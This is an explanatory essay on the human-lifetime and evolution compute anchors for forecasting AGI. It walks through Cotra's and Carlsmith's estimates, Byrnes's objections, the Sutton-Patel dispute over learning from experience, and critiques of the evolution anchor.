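# The human-lifetime and evolution compute anchors as estimates for AGI that learns from experience

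## What do the two anchors measure, and what is the dispute about experience?

Biological anchors are estimates of how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a capable human mind can. Forecasters base them on the human brain, the one general intelligence that certainly exists, by estimating how much computation went into producing it. The lifetime anchor is the number of operations one brain performs from birth to adulthood, roughly 10^24. The evolution anchor is the number performed by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons appeared, roughly 10^41.

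Both anchors are best known from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The evolution anchor's compute total is 10^17 times the human-lifetime anchor's. AI companies passed the human-lifetime total years ago, but nobody could afford the evolution total.

### Units and scale

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed, while FLOP measures the total computation in a finished job. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Most public figures for it come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch includes both the main training and any later fine-tuning, and it counts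 a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes enough detail. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Multiplying 175 billion by 300 billion by six gives about 3×10^23 FLOP.

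The largest known training run as of 2026 is xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

The true maximum may well be higher, partly because companies publish less than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Six years of that growth from GPT-3 would give about 5×10^27 FLOP, though this is probably too high because GPT-3 was large for its time. Outside guesses for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, are near 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes one such speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. A calculation in the online discussion *My picture of the present in AI* gets 1.3×10^27 FLOP by assuming that 200,000 Nvidia H100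 chips, each capable of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, ran for three months at 40% of full speed.

Some evidence points the other way. A pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026), reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic said most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Mythos to be an exception. The working figure is therefore 5×10^26 FLOP, though a value two or three times higher would not be surprising. Epoch's error bands run from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to about 30 for speculative entries. These uncertainties hardly matter next to a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude.

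Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. The adjustment is needed because better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms a hundred times more efficient than those of 2020 counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute.

The multiplier is rougher than it looks, though. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, one technique is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If he is right, the gain since 2020 depends on the size of the run, and no one has been able to measure it at 10^28 FLOP, let alone at 10^41.

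Sample efficiency is a different quantity, which measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Humans are very sample-efficient. Cotra converts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens into human reading time and gets about 100 billion seconds, or a hundred lifetimes of 32 years each, yet GPT-3 still fell well short of human ability. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing it, took about 200 lifetimes, so the gap isn't limited to learning from text. The lifetime anchor is only as plausible as closing this gap or making up for it with a smaller model.

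### Cotra's method

Cotra's report is about transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. That is not quite the same target as AGI, but the biological part of the argument applies to AGI too, because the human brain serves as proof that both are possible.

The method has three steps.

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution spread over many orders of magnitude, and the anchors come in here.
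2. Project how many FLOP a developer could afford in each later year. As Epoch AI summarises the report, Cotra has the price of computation halving about every two and a half years, algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to three years, and spending on a single run growing until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
3. Read off the date. In the plain-language account by Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, it falls where the amount that AI labs are able to spend becomes equal to the expense of the training run.

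Suppose, as an invented example, that the requirement is 10^30 FLOP. AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP and by Cotra's estimate cost about $1 million. At that rate, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and the run would have cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement at the same pace. The cost then falls by a factor of four every two and a half years, reaching about $40 billion by 2030. The forecast is 2030 if some developer will pay that much, or six or seven years later if nobody will ever pay more than $1 billion. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only about four years, which is why such wide distributions can still yield a forecast. An error of seventeen orders of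 magnitude would move it by about 70 years.

Cotra uses six anchors for the first step. The lifetime anchor assumes that human-built learning systems will be about as efficient as a growing child's brain, up to a constant factor. An inefficiency factor centred on 1,000 raises the estimate from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then raises the median to 10^28 because companies had already trained models at the low end of the range without transformative results. The evolution anchor assumes that developers will have to repeat something like natural selection's whole search, using about as much computation. The remaining four anchors start from the brain's computing speed and extrapolate the rest, mostly from machine-learning trends.

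| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | ~10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | ~10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | ~3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | ~3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | ~10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | ~10^41 | 10% |
| None of these (more is needed) | no estimate | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's report. Secondary accounts differ in places. For example, Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon.

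Each weight is Cotra's probability that the *smallest* sufficient amount of computation lies where that anchor puts it. The 10% on evolution is therefore not the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. That chance is the sum of the weights on all six anchors, about 90%. In the report, the evolution anchor is almost a ceiling, since Cotra thinks that much computation would very probably be enough but doubts that so much will be necessary. The lifetime anchor is close to a floor, and Cotra calls it unlikely.

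Together the two anchors carry only 15% of the weight, but they deserve separate treatment because they depend less than the others on the machine learning of 2020. The neural network and genome anchors require an estimate of how much more data a model needs as it gets bigger, which Cotra takes from existing systems. The lifetime and evolution totals don't require that estimate or any assumption about the size of the model. Anyone who expects AGI to come from a different kind of learner has good reason to distrust extrapolations from existing systems, which leaves only these two anchors.

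### The dispute about experience

One side expects AGI to come from models that first imitate people. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict human text and other recorded data. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and a reward marks the attempts that worked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for this order in *Richard Sutton*, his interview with the computer scientist. He says a learner that knows nothing will almost never solve a hard problem by chance, so there is nothing to reward. A model that has absorbed human ways of approaching problems gets some answers right, and can then learn from experience. As evidence, he cites the gold medals that models built this way have won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He adds that people learn similarly, since nobody could work out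 from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, and the young have to copy their elders first.

The other side expects AGI from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. Its best-known proponents are Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. In the interview with Patel, Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, but not what would have happened if the model had acted itself. In his view, without a goal or consequences to check against, nothing makes one output right and another wrong, so there is no real knowledge for later learning to build on. He thinks an intelligent system needs a continuing stream of sensation, action and reward, and the ability to change its behaviour to increase the reward. Animals learn this way without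 a teacher ("Squirrels don't go to school"), and Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel and Sutton disagree mainly about whether a model of human text is a sound place to start. Patel grants that most of the computation in future systems will probably go into learning from experience, and Sutton grants that culture passes on by imitation, though he calls it a small thing on top of trial and error. Sutton argues from history that methods that build in human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that scale with computation alone. He allows that this isn't inevitable, and speculates that it happens because researchers get locked into the approach they know. This history is a reason to expect a better method some day, but it tells us very little about how much computation that method would need.

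### Two loops

Turning the dispute into a number requires separating two processes that shaped the human mind. The inner loop is learning within one life. A child acts, sees what follows, and the connections in its brain change, over seconds or years depending on the lesson. The outer loop is the search for the system that does this learning. In nature, that search was evolution. Each trial lasts a whole life, the score is the number of surviving offspring, and the genome changes from one trial to the next. Very little information passes from the outer loop to the inner one. Cotra puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's 10^14 or more connections. But it can hold a plan for building a brain that learns well, along with some head starts. Cotra mentions that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, physical objects and the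 structure of language.

The lifetime anchor covers the compute for one pass through the inner loop, which is learning within a single human life. It excludes the outer loop, the evolution that produced the learning system. The evolution anchor covers the outer loop, including all the lives lived within it, and totals about 10^17 times the compute of one human upbringing.

AI development also has both loops. A training run is the inner loop, and the outer loop is the work of researchers who try out architectures and training methods and keep those that do well. Neither anchor estimates how much compute the outer loop takes when people run it with theory, hindsight and a brain to study. Each rests instead on an assumption that Cotra doubts. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers find a learner nearly as good as a baby's brain, and the search adds no compute. Under the evolution anchor, their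 ingenuity saves almost no compute compared with simulating natural selection from a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons.

Sutton's favourite example falls between the two anchors. An infant waving its hands, with nobody showing it how, is learning purely from experience, and all of that learning belongs to the inner loop. But the infant can learn this way only because hundreds of millions of years of selection produced a brain that can. A developer who wants a similar agent has to get that ability from somewhere, and the amount of compute needed depends mostly on the source.

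## How is the lifetime estimate calculated?

The lifetime estimate multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time an intelligent person takes to get from infancy to peak productivity. Cotra uses about 10^15 FLOP/s for the speed and roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, for the time, which gives about 10^24 FLOP.

Other ways of counting the billion seconds would each change the total by less than an order of magnitude. Stopping at age 20 would lower it to about 6×10^23 FLOP, and leaving out sleep would remove roughly another third. Starting at conception, when genes begin to direct the brain's development, would add less than a year. The brain's computing speed is far less certain, because neurons don't do arithmetic and someone has to decide how many operations their activity is equivalent to.

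### Where 10^15 FLOP/s comes from

The speed comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy. Forecasters still rely on it. For example, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the figure of 10^15 without recalculating it.

Carlsmith looks for a speed that would be enough for a computer to do the brain's cognitive tasks, given the right software. He doesn't look for the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, since he thinks that phrase has no single clear meaning. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge in order to build a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. So 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of a sufficient speed, not a measurement of the brain or a minimum for AGI.

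He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work done by the brain's parts. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it raises or lowers the voltage of other neurons. The method multiplies three quantities:

- **Synapses:** 10^14 to 10^15. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.
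- **Firing rate:** 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes cost energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
- **FLOP per spike at each synapse:** 1 to 100. One is enough if all that matters is adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over time, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets 40 FLOP.

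The low ends multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ends to 10^17, with 10^15 in the middle.

This covers only the synapses. A simulation must also work out whether each neuron fires in response to its inputs. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. The compute required then depends on how detailed the neuron model has to be.

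| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated 100 times a second | ~10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified equation for spiking | ~10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | ~10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to copy one detailed cortical neuron | ~10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well. He concedes that many of those tests used cells in a dish, or the retina, and may be weak evidence about the rest of a living brain. He also thinks 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to cover the changes in synapses that make up learning. The lifetime anchor needs the estimate to cover these changes because it uses the brain's learning as a model for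 a training run.

Carlsmith's other three methods serve mostly as checks. The functional method takes the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second and got 10^14 for the whole brain, though the retina may not be typical. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, Anders Sandberg calculated that it can perform at most about 2×10^22 irreversible operations per second. The communication method compares how fast signals move within brains and computers, and assumes that both have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. The research group AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s this way, but Carlsmith hasn't vetted the method.

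He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The lifetime total therefore also has a very wide range. The last column below includes the inefficiency factor of 1,000.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Total × 1,000 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 10^26 |
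| 10^15 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 10^33 |

If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, training GPT-3 used about 30 human lifetimes of computation. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it used a tiny fraction of one lifetime, but Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP equals about five. The largest known training run therefore exceeds the unadjusted lifetime total across the whole range that Carlsmith finds plausible. A lifetime would be out of reach only at something like 10^21 FLOP/s, where it would require about 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

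### The case for 10^14

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he starts from the mechanistic method and changes its inputs. He uses 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15 because he thinks the larger count comes partly from treating all neurons like the big pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 per second than to 1, once fast-firing cells with few synapses are weighted properly. He assumes one FLOP per spike at each synapse because much of what happens there may amount to simple logic. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

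All the figures so far assume a computer that imitates neurons, but an engineer who understood what a circuit of neurons computes could program the computation directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes would divide his estimate by perhaps 100 for this, though he admits he has no justification for that number. Taken literally, his steps give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which gives 10^23 FLOP for a lifetime.

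The changes to the synapse count and firing rate are modest, and Carlsmith's range already allows for them. The factor of 100 matters more and is harder to judge. Byrnes illustrates it with emulators, programs that let a PC run games written for an old console. A programmer who wanted a perfect copy of the Super Nintendo struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while good-enough emulators had run in the 1990s on 25-megahertz machines, with about 1/120 of the clock speed. But the people who wrote the good-enough emulators could see what the game was supposed to do. Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists don't know what task a given circuit performs in most of the brain, so nobody can yet tell which details are safe to leave out.

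Byrnes also asks an easier question than Cotra does. He estimates the compute needed to run an AGI after researchers have had a few years to make it efficient, whereas Cotra estimates the compute needed to train the first transformative model. The first AGI could easily rely on brute force because researchers have missed some principle the brain uses to save computation, which Byrnes says is the most likely way for his estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

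### How much does one neuron compute?

The strongest reason to suspect that 10^15 is too low is that dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, do some computation themselves. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds everything up. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of recent work, describes branches that produce local spikes and act as partly independent computing units. In human cortex, a single branch can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A classic artificial neural network needs an extra layer of units to do that.

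Human neurons also seem to have more of this machinery than the rodent neurons that supply most of the data. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) reports measurements by Kanari and colleagues in which the dendrites of one common type of cortical neuron have a total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes simulations by Eyal and colleagues in which a human neuron could produce about 25 independent local spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron.

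This needn't raise the total by much. Carlsmith allows 11 FLOP for each extra unit in a dendrite, ten to transform its summed input and one to add the result to the rest. If every neuron in the brain had 25 such units, and a simulation updated all of them a thousand times a second, they would require about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range. This is an overestimate, because many neurons are much smaller than the ones in these studies. Hu and colleagues note that neuroscientists still disagree about the size of the smallest unit that matters. Putting one at each of 10^14 synapses would raise the figure to about 10^18 FLOP/s.

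The estimate would be too low if each unit did something much harder than a ten-FLOP transformation. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence that this happens. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a single hidden layer was enough. By Carlsmith's calculation, a seven-layer network for every neuron would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which would make a lifetime 2×10^30 FLOP. He doesn't give this figure much weight, since a smaller network might do as well. Besides, the effort needed to predict something doesn't measure what it can compute. Hurricanes, for example, take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as computers.

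Dendrites may be useful for saving wiring as well as for computing power. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) compares artificial networks with and without dendrites at an equal computing budget. A layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs each has 64 connections, as does a layer of four units with four dendrites each and four inputs per dendrite. But the second layer has half as many units sending signals to the rest of the network. If the brain uses dendrites mainly to save wiring, they are weak evidence for a higher FLOP count.

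None of this work settles how detailed a model has to be, and it may be a while before anyone can. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) attributes the limits of current brain models to a lack of experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms. For now, 10^15 remains a reasonable central guess, with a longer tail above it than below.

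### The factor of 1,000

If human engineers could build a learner exactly as good as a child's brain, the estimate would stop at 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies it by an inefficiency factor because she expects them to do worse. Scott Alexander, who explains the report for a general audience in *Biological Anchors* (2022), notes that intuition could go either way here. Human designers might beat the blind chance of evolution, but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Cotra gives four reasons for expecting the brain to win:

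1. Existing systems need far more data than a person does. AlphaStar took about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, far more even than GPT-3 or OpenAI Five.
2. A less efficient design costs extra twice. If a model needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s, it will tend to have more parameters too, and models with more parameters need more data. A tenfold increase in speed therefore raises training compute about a hundredfold.
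3. Human artefacts usually compare badly with natural ones. A brief survey by Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, found that they take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing, since it is what produces the adult mind.
4. Babies have a head start from evolution. Even if developers can give a model the same head start fairly easily, they may need some trial and error to do it, or some extra training for the model to catch up.

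She settles on 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", with a very wide spread and a longer tail towards higher values. This gives 10^27 FLOP. She then rules out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 and discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. These adjustments remove about 30% of the probability and raise her final median to 10^28.

### Does the factor count the same thing twice?

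Byrnes objects that Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s already includes the inferiority of computers. The brain has no FLOP of its own, so Carlsmith estimated how many a computer would need to do the brain's work. Byrnes compares this to energy use. On the hardware figures he uses, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would be absurd to raise that estimate to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times worse than natural ones, because 200 kilowatts is already the power draw of a human artefact.

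This works well against the third reason, because a general comparison between artefacts and organisms tells us little more once somebody has made the specific comparison. But it doesn't address the first reason, where Cotra has a good answer. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to run a brain-like system for one second, but not how many seconds such a system would need in order to learn. A machine that ran at exactly the brain's speed but needed as much data as GPT-3 would need a hundred lifetimes, or 10^26 FLOP. If it needed as much data as AlphaStar, it would need 10^28 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^27 FLOP, which matches the estimate from the factor of 1,000 without relying on a comparison with artefacts.

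Byrnes would reply that these data requirements belong to the wrong kind of learner. If AGI runs on the same principles as the brain, it should learn from about as much experience as a brain does. That seems right, but it is an argument about algorithms and doesn't depend on the charge of double counting. Cotra could also point out that Carlsmith assumes ample memory and ignores the overhead of moving data, so his figure doesn't account for every shortcoming of a real computer.

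Byrnes goes further and argues that the factor should be well below one after a few years of improvement. He extends the calculator argument to a central pattern generator, a small circuit that produces a rhythm, such as a ring of 30 neurons with a wave of activity travelling around it. A programmer could replace the whole ring with one line of code for a sine wave. Silicon chips also carry out sequential steps millions of times faster than neurons, so they can use methods that no brain could.

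Carlsmith describes real circuits that allow a partial test. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use its elaborate chemistry to take logarithms, multiply and add. This supports Byrnes, because a computer can do those operations directly. The stomach of crabs and related animals contains a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms for the muscles, much like Byrnes's example, and Carlsmith thinks a program could probably reproduce the rhythms without simulating any neurons. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told him that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models can't capture. The single line of code would therefore reproduce the rhythm but miss part of what the circuit does. These circuits also have fixed jobs, whereas the lifetime anchor depends on the parts of the brain that learn,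 and nobody has yet reduced those to a few lines of code.

The right factor depends on the kind of learner. For networks like those of 2020, 1,000 is reasonable and may be too low, since GPT-3 and AlphaStar used all that data without becoming generally intelligent. For a learner that works on the brain's principles, the main reason for using 1,000 no longer applies, and a factor near one is a better central guess. The first working version would probably have a higher factor than that, and later versions might have a lower one.

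### Why only 5%?

One of Cotra's two main reasons for giving the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% is that it conflicts with how much data neural networks are known to need. Suppose a transformative model has about 10^15 parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the human brain, and runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. Extrapolation from existing networks suggests that training it would take orders of magnitude more computation than the lifetime anchor allows, even if it could learn something from every second of experience.

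Cotra saw two ways around this and doubted both. A much smaller model might be enough, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s and learning from examples a few seconds long. But this would require human designs to be far more efficient than the brain, and the important skills to be learnable without long-term feedback. Or researchers might find a way to train a large model on much less data than the trends suggest. Cotra knew of no plausible way to do that within the two to five years of work that her definition allows.

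Her other reason is that the anchor makes AGI suspiciously cheap. Even with the factor of 1,000, it implied a substantial chance that a transformative model could have been trained with less computation than AlphaStar, and a large chance that one could have been trained for $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies could have paid that, and the rewards would have been enormous, so Cotra infers that they hadn't done it because it wouldn't have worked. She adds that the anchor implies the world economy would jump from about 3% growth a year to about 30% with no stage in between, whereas technologies usually arrive more gradually.

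Both are good reasons to doubt that the algorithms of 2020 could produce AGI with this much compute, which was Cotra's question. They are much weaker reasons if the algorithm is one that nobody has found. A different kind of learner could need far less data than existing networks, as the brain does. And no company could have bought AGI for $30 million in 2020 if no one knew what program to run. Larger training runs since then have covered most of the range between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP that Cotra discounted, but they used familiar kinds of neural networks, so their failure to produce AGI is also weak evidence about an undiscovered algorithm.

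The market argument still has some force, because the rewards for finding a learner as efficient as a child have been obvious for years. If such an algorithm were easy to find, somebody would probably have found it by now. That is evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find, but not about how much computation it would use. Cotra's 5% is the probability that methods like those of 2020 could learn with about as little computation as her adjusted lifetime estimate implies. Anyone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of learner needs a different probability, and would have to base it mostly on a judgement about how hard that learner is to find.

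## How is the evolution estimate calculated?

The evolution estimate multiplies together the number of animals alive at a typical moment, the computing speed of a typical nervous system, and the time since the first neurons. Cotra uses about 10^21 animals, 10^4 FLOP/s per animal and 10^16 seconds. Together the animals perform 10^25 FLOP per second, which gives 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a worm about a millimetre long. Nematodes are so numerous that, on Cotra's figures, they collectively perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 7×10^24 FLOP/s of seven billion people. There were no people for nearly all of the period, and never more than about ten million before farming, so very small animals account for most of the total.

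Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that at 10^25 FLOP/s, the training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 would take a second or two. Epoch AI puts that run at 2×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4's training run would take less than a minute. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the anchor seriously because so much less computation has already achieved so much.

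### Which factor matters most?

The length of time is the least problematic part of the estimate. Cotra dates the first neurons to when animals split from other life, about 600 million years (2×10^16 seconds) ago. Rounding up to a billion years gives 3×10^16 seconds.

Cotra's figure of 10^21 animals is also fairly well supported, though a little higher than two estimates based on nematode counts. *How many neurons are there?* (2018), a blog post that Paul Christiano commissioned, starts from a study that found an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil across 12 sites. Scaled up to the world, that gives about 3×10^20 nematodes in soil, and surveys of the ocean floor add another 9×10^19. An older figure of several million per square metre gives 7×10^20.

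The same post's neuron estimates provide a check on Cotra's total. It estimates that 10^23 to 10^24 neurons are alive today, mostly in nematodes, fish and small land animals such as mites and springtails. It puts the total over the history of life at 1×10^32 to 7×10^32 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron living for one year. Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the neuron-years come to 1×10^41 to 7×10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

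The weak point is the figure of 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Cotra's figure for the human brain implies about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, 300 times as much. Some difference makes sense, because a worm's neuron has tens of synapses and a human one has thousands, but it isn't clear where fish belong on this scale. The post estimates 1.5×10^31 to 5×10^31 neuron-years for vertebrates, most of them in fish. If those neurons did as much computation as human ones, vertebrates alone would account for 5×10^42 to 2×10^43 FLOP, and nematodes would add little to the total. That probably overestimates the computation in fish, but it shows that the total could easily be 10 or 100 times higher.

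Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already done a similar calculation with insects. They took 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, multiplied by ten to account for everything else, and got 10^25 neurons. They then considered neuron models ranging from ones that treat a group of neurons as a unit to ones that simulate the separate compartments of each cell.

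| Factor | Cotra's value | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | 2×10^16 to 3×10^16 |
| Neurons alive at one time | ~3×10^23 (10^21 worms × 302) | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | ~33 | 1 to 10^10 |

The estimate therefore depends far more on the compute assumed per neuron than on anything else. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a computer replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP in total. (The low end looks like an error, since their inputs give about 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3×10^41 FLOP.) The high end assumes that neurons are simulated in more detail than Carlsmith thinks necessary even for the human brain. Still, nobody can check Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm against a working worm simulation.

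### The missing environment

Cotra's sum counts the computation inside nervous systems but leaves out the environment they evolved in. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animal's surroundings. Even training AlphaGo required keeping track of the Go board as well as running the model.

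How much compute this adds depends on the simulated world. Sempere's smallest example is the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer that runs at about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. A larger one is a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running such programs for a billion years would take 5×10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4×10^29 FLOP for an atmospheric model, both of which are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

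But these figures are for a single computer, and 10^21 animals would have to share the world it simulates. If developers used as much compute for the environment as for the brains, the total would only double. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square metres, so the environment would get 2×10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough for one copy of Minecraft every 25 square metres. That might be enough for animals the size of a dog, but not for the two million worms per square metre that Cotra's population implies, if the details of their lives matter. Running a separate copy of Minecraft for every worm would take 5×10^48 FLOP.

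Cotra thought the brains would probably still account for most of the computation, because game-playing systems use about as much computation as the games they play. Shulman and Bostrom add that a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. A developer could use abstract problems or simple games designed to reward reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom in the human population, multiplied the computation by a million to cover everything else, and got 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is too low for an accurate simulation of molecules, though they also doubt that every atom in every human mattered.

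Researchers already run small worlds of this kind. Kakade, Brantley and Walsman (2025) simulate agents with no reward or goal, which reproduce, mutate and compete in an environment that they change as they act. Their aim is to see which behaviours appear as the world and the population grow, not to produce one very capable agent. Nobody yet knows the simplest world that could produce general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify one and gave up, partly because any answer would rest on a guess about what evolution could have done rather than on what it did.

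I think Sempere's objection does most damage to people who treat 10^41 as a ceiling.

If the true figure is a few orders of magnitude higher, a forecast that gives the anchor 10% of the weight changes little. But the argument that AGI must arrive once 10^41 FLOP is affordable fails, because simulating the environment might take more compute than simulating the brains, and better learning algorithms wouldn't necessarily reduce the compute the environment needs.

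### An estimate from energy

Another way to estimate the total ignores the animals and starts from sunlight. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil:

1. The Earth absorbs about 4×10^24 joules a year.
2. By Landauer's principle, at 3 kelvin (close to the temperature of empty space), this energy would pay for erasing at most 10^47 bits a year.
3. Erdil then lowers the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude. The Earth's surface is at 300 kelvin, not 3. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems work far above the minimum energy, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution.

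This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

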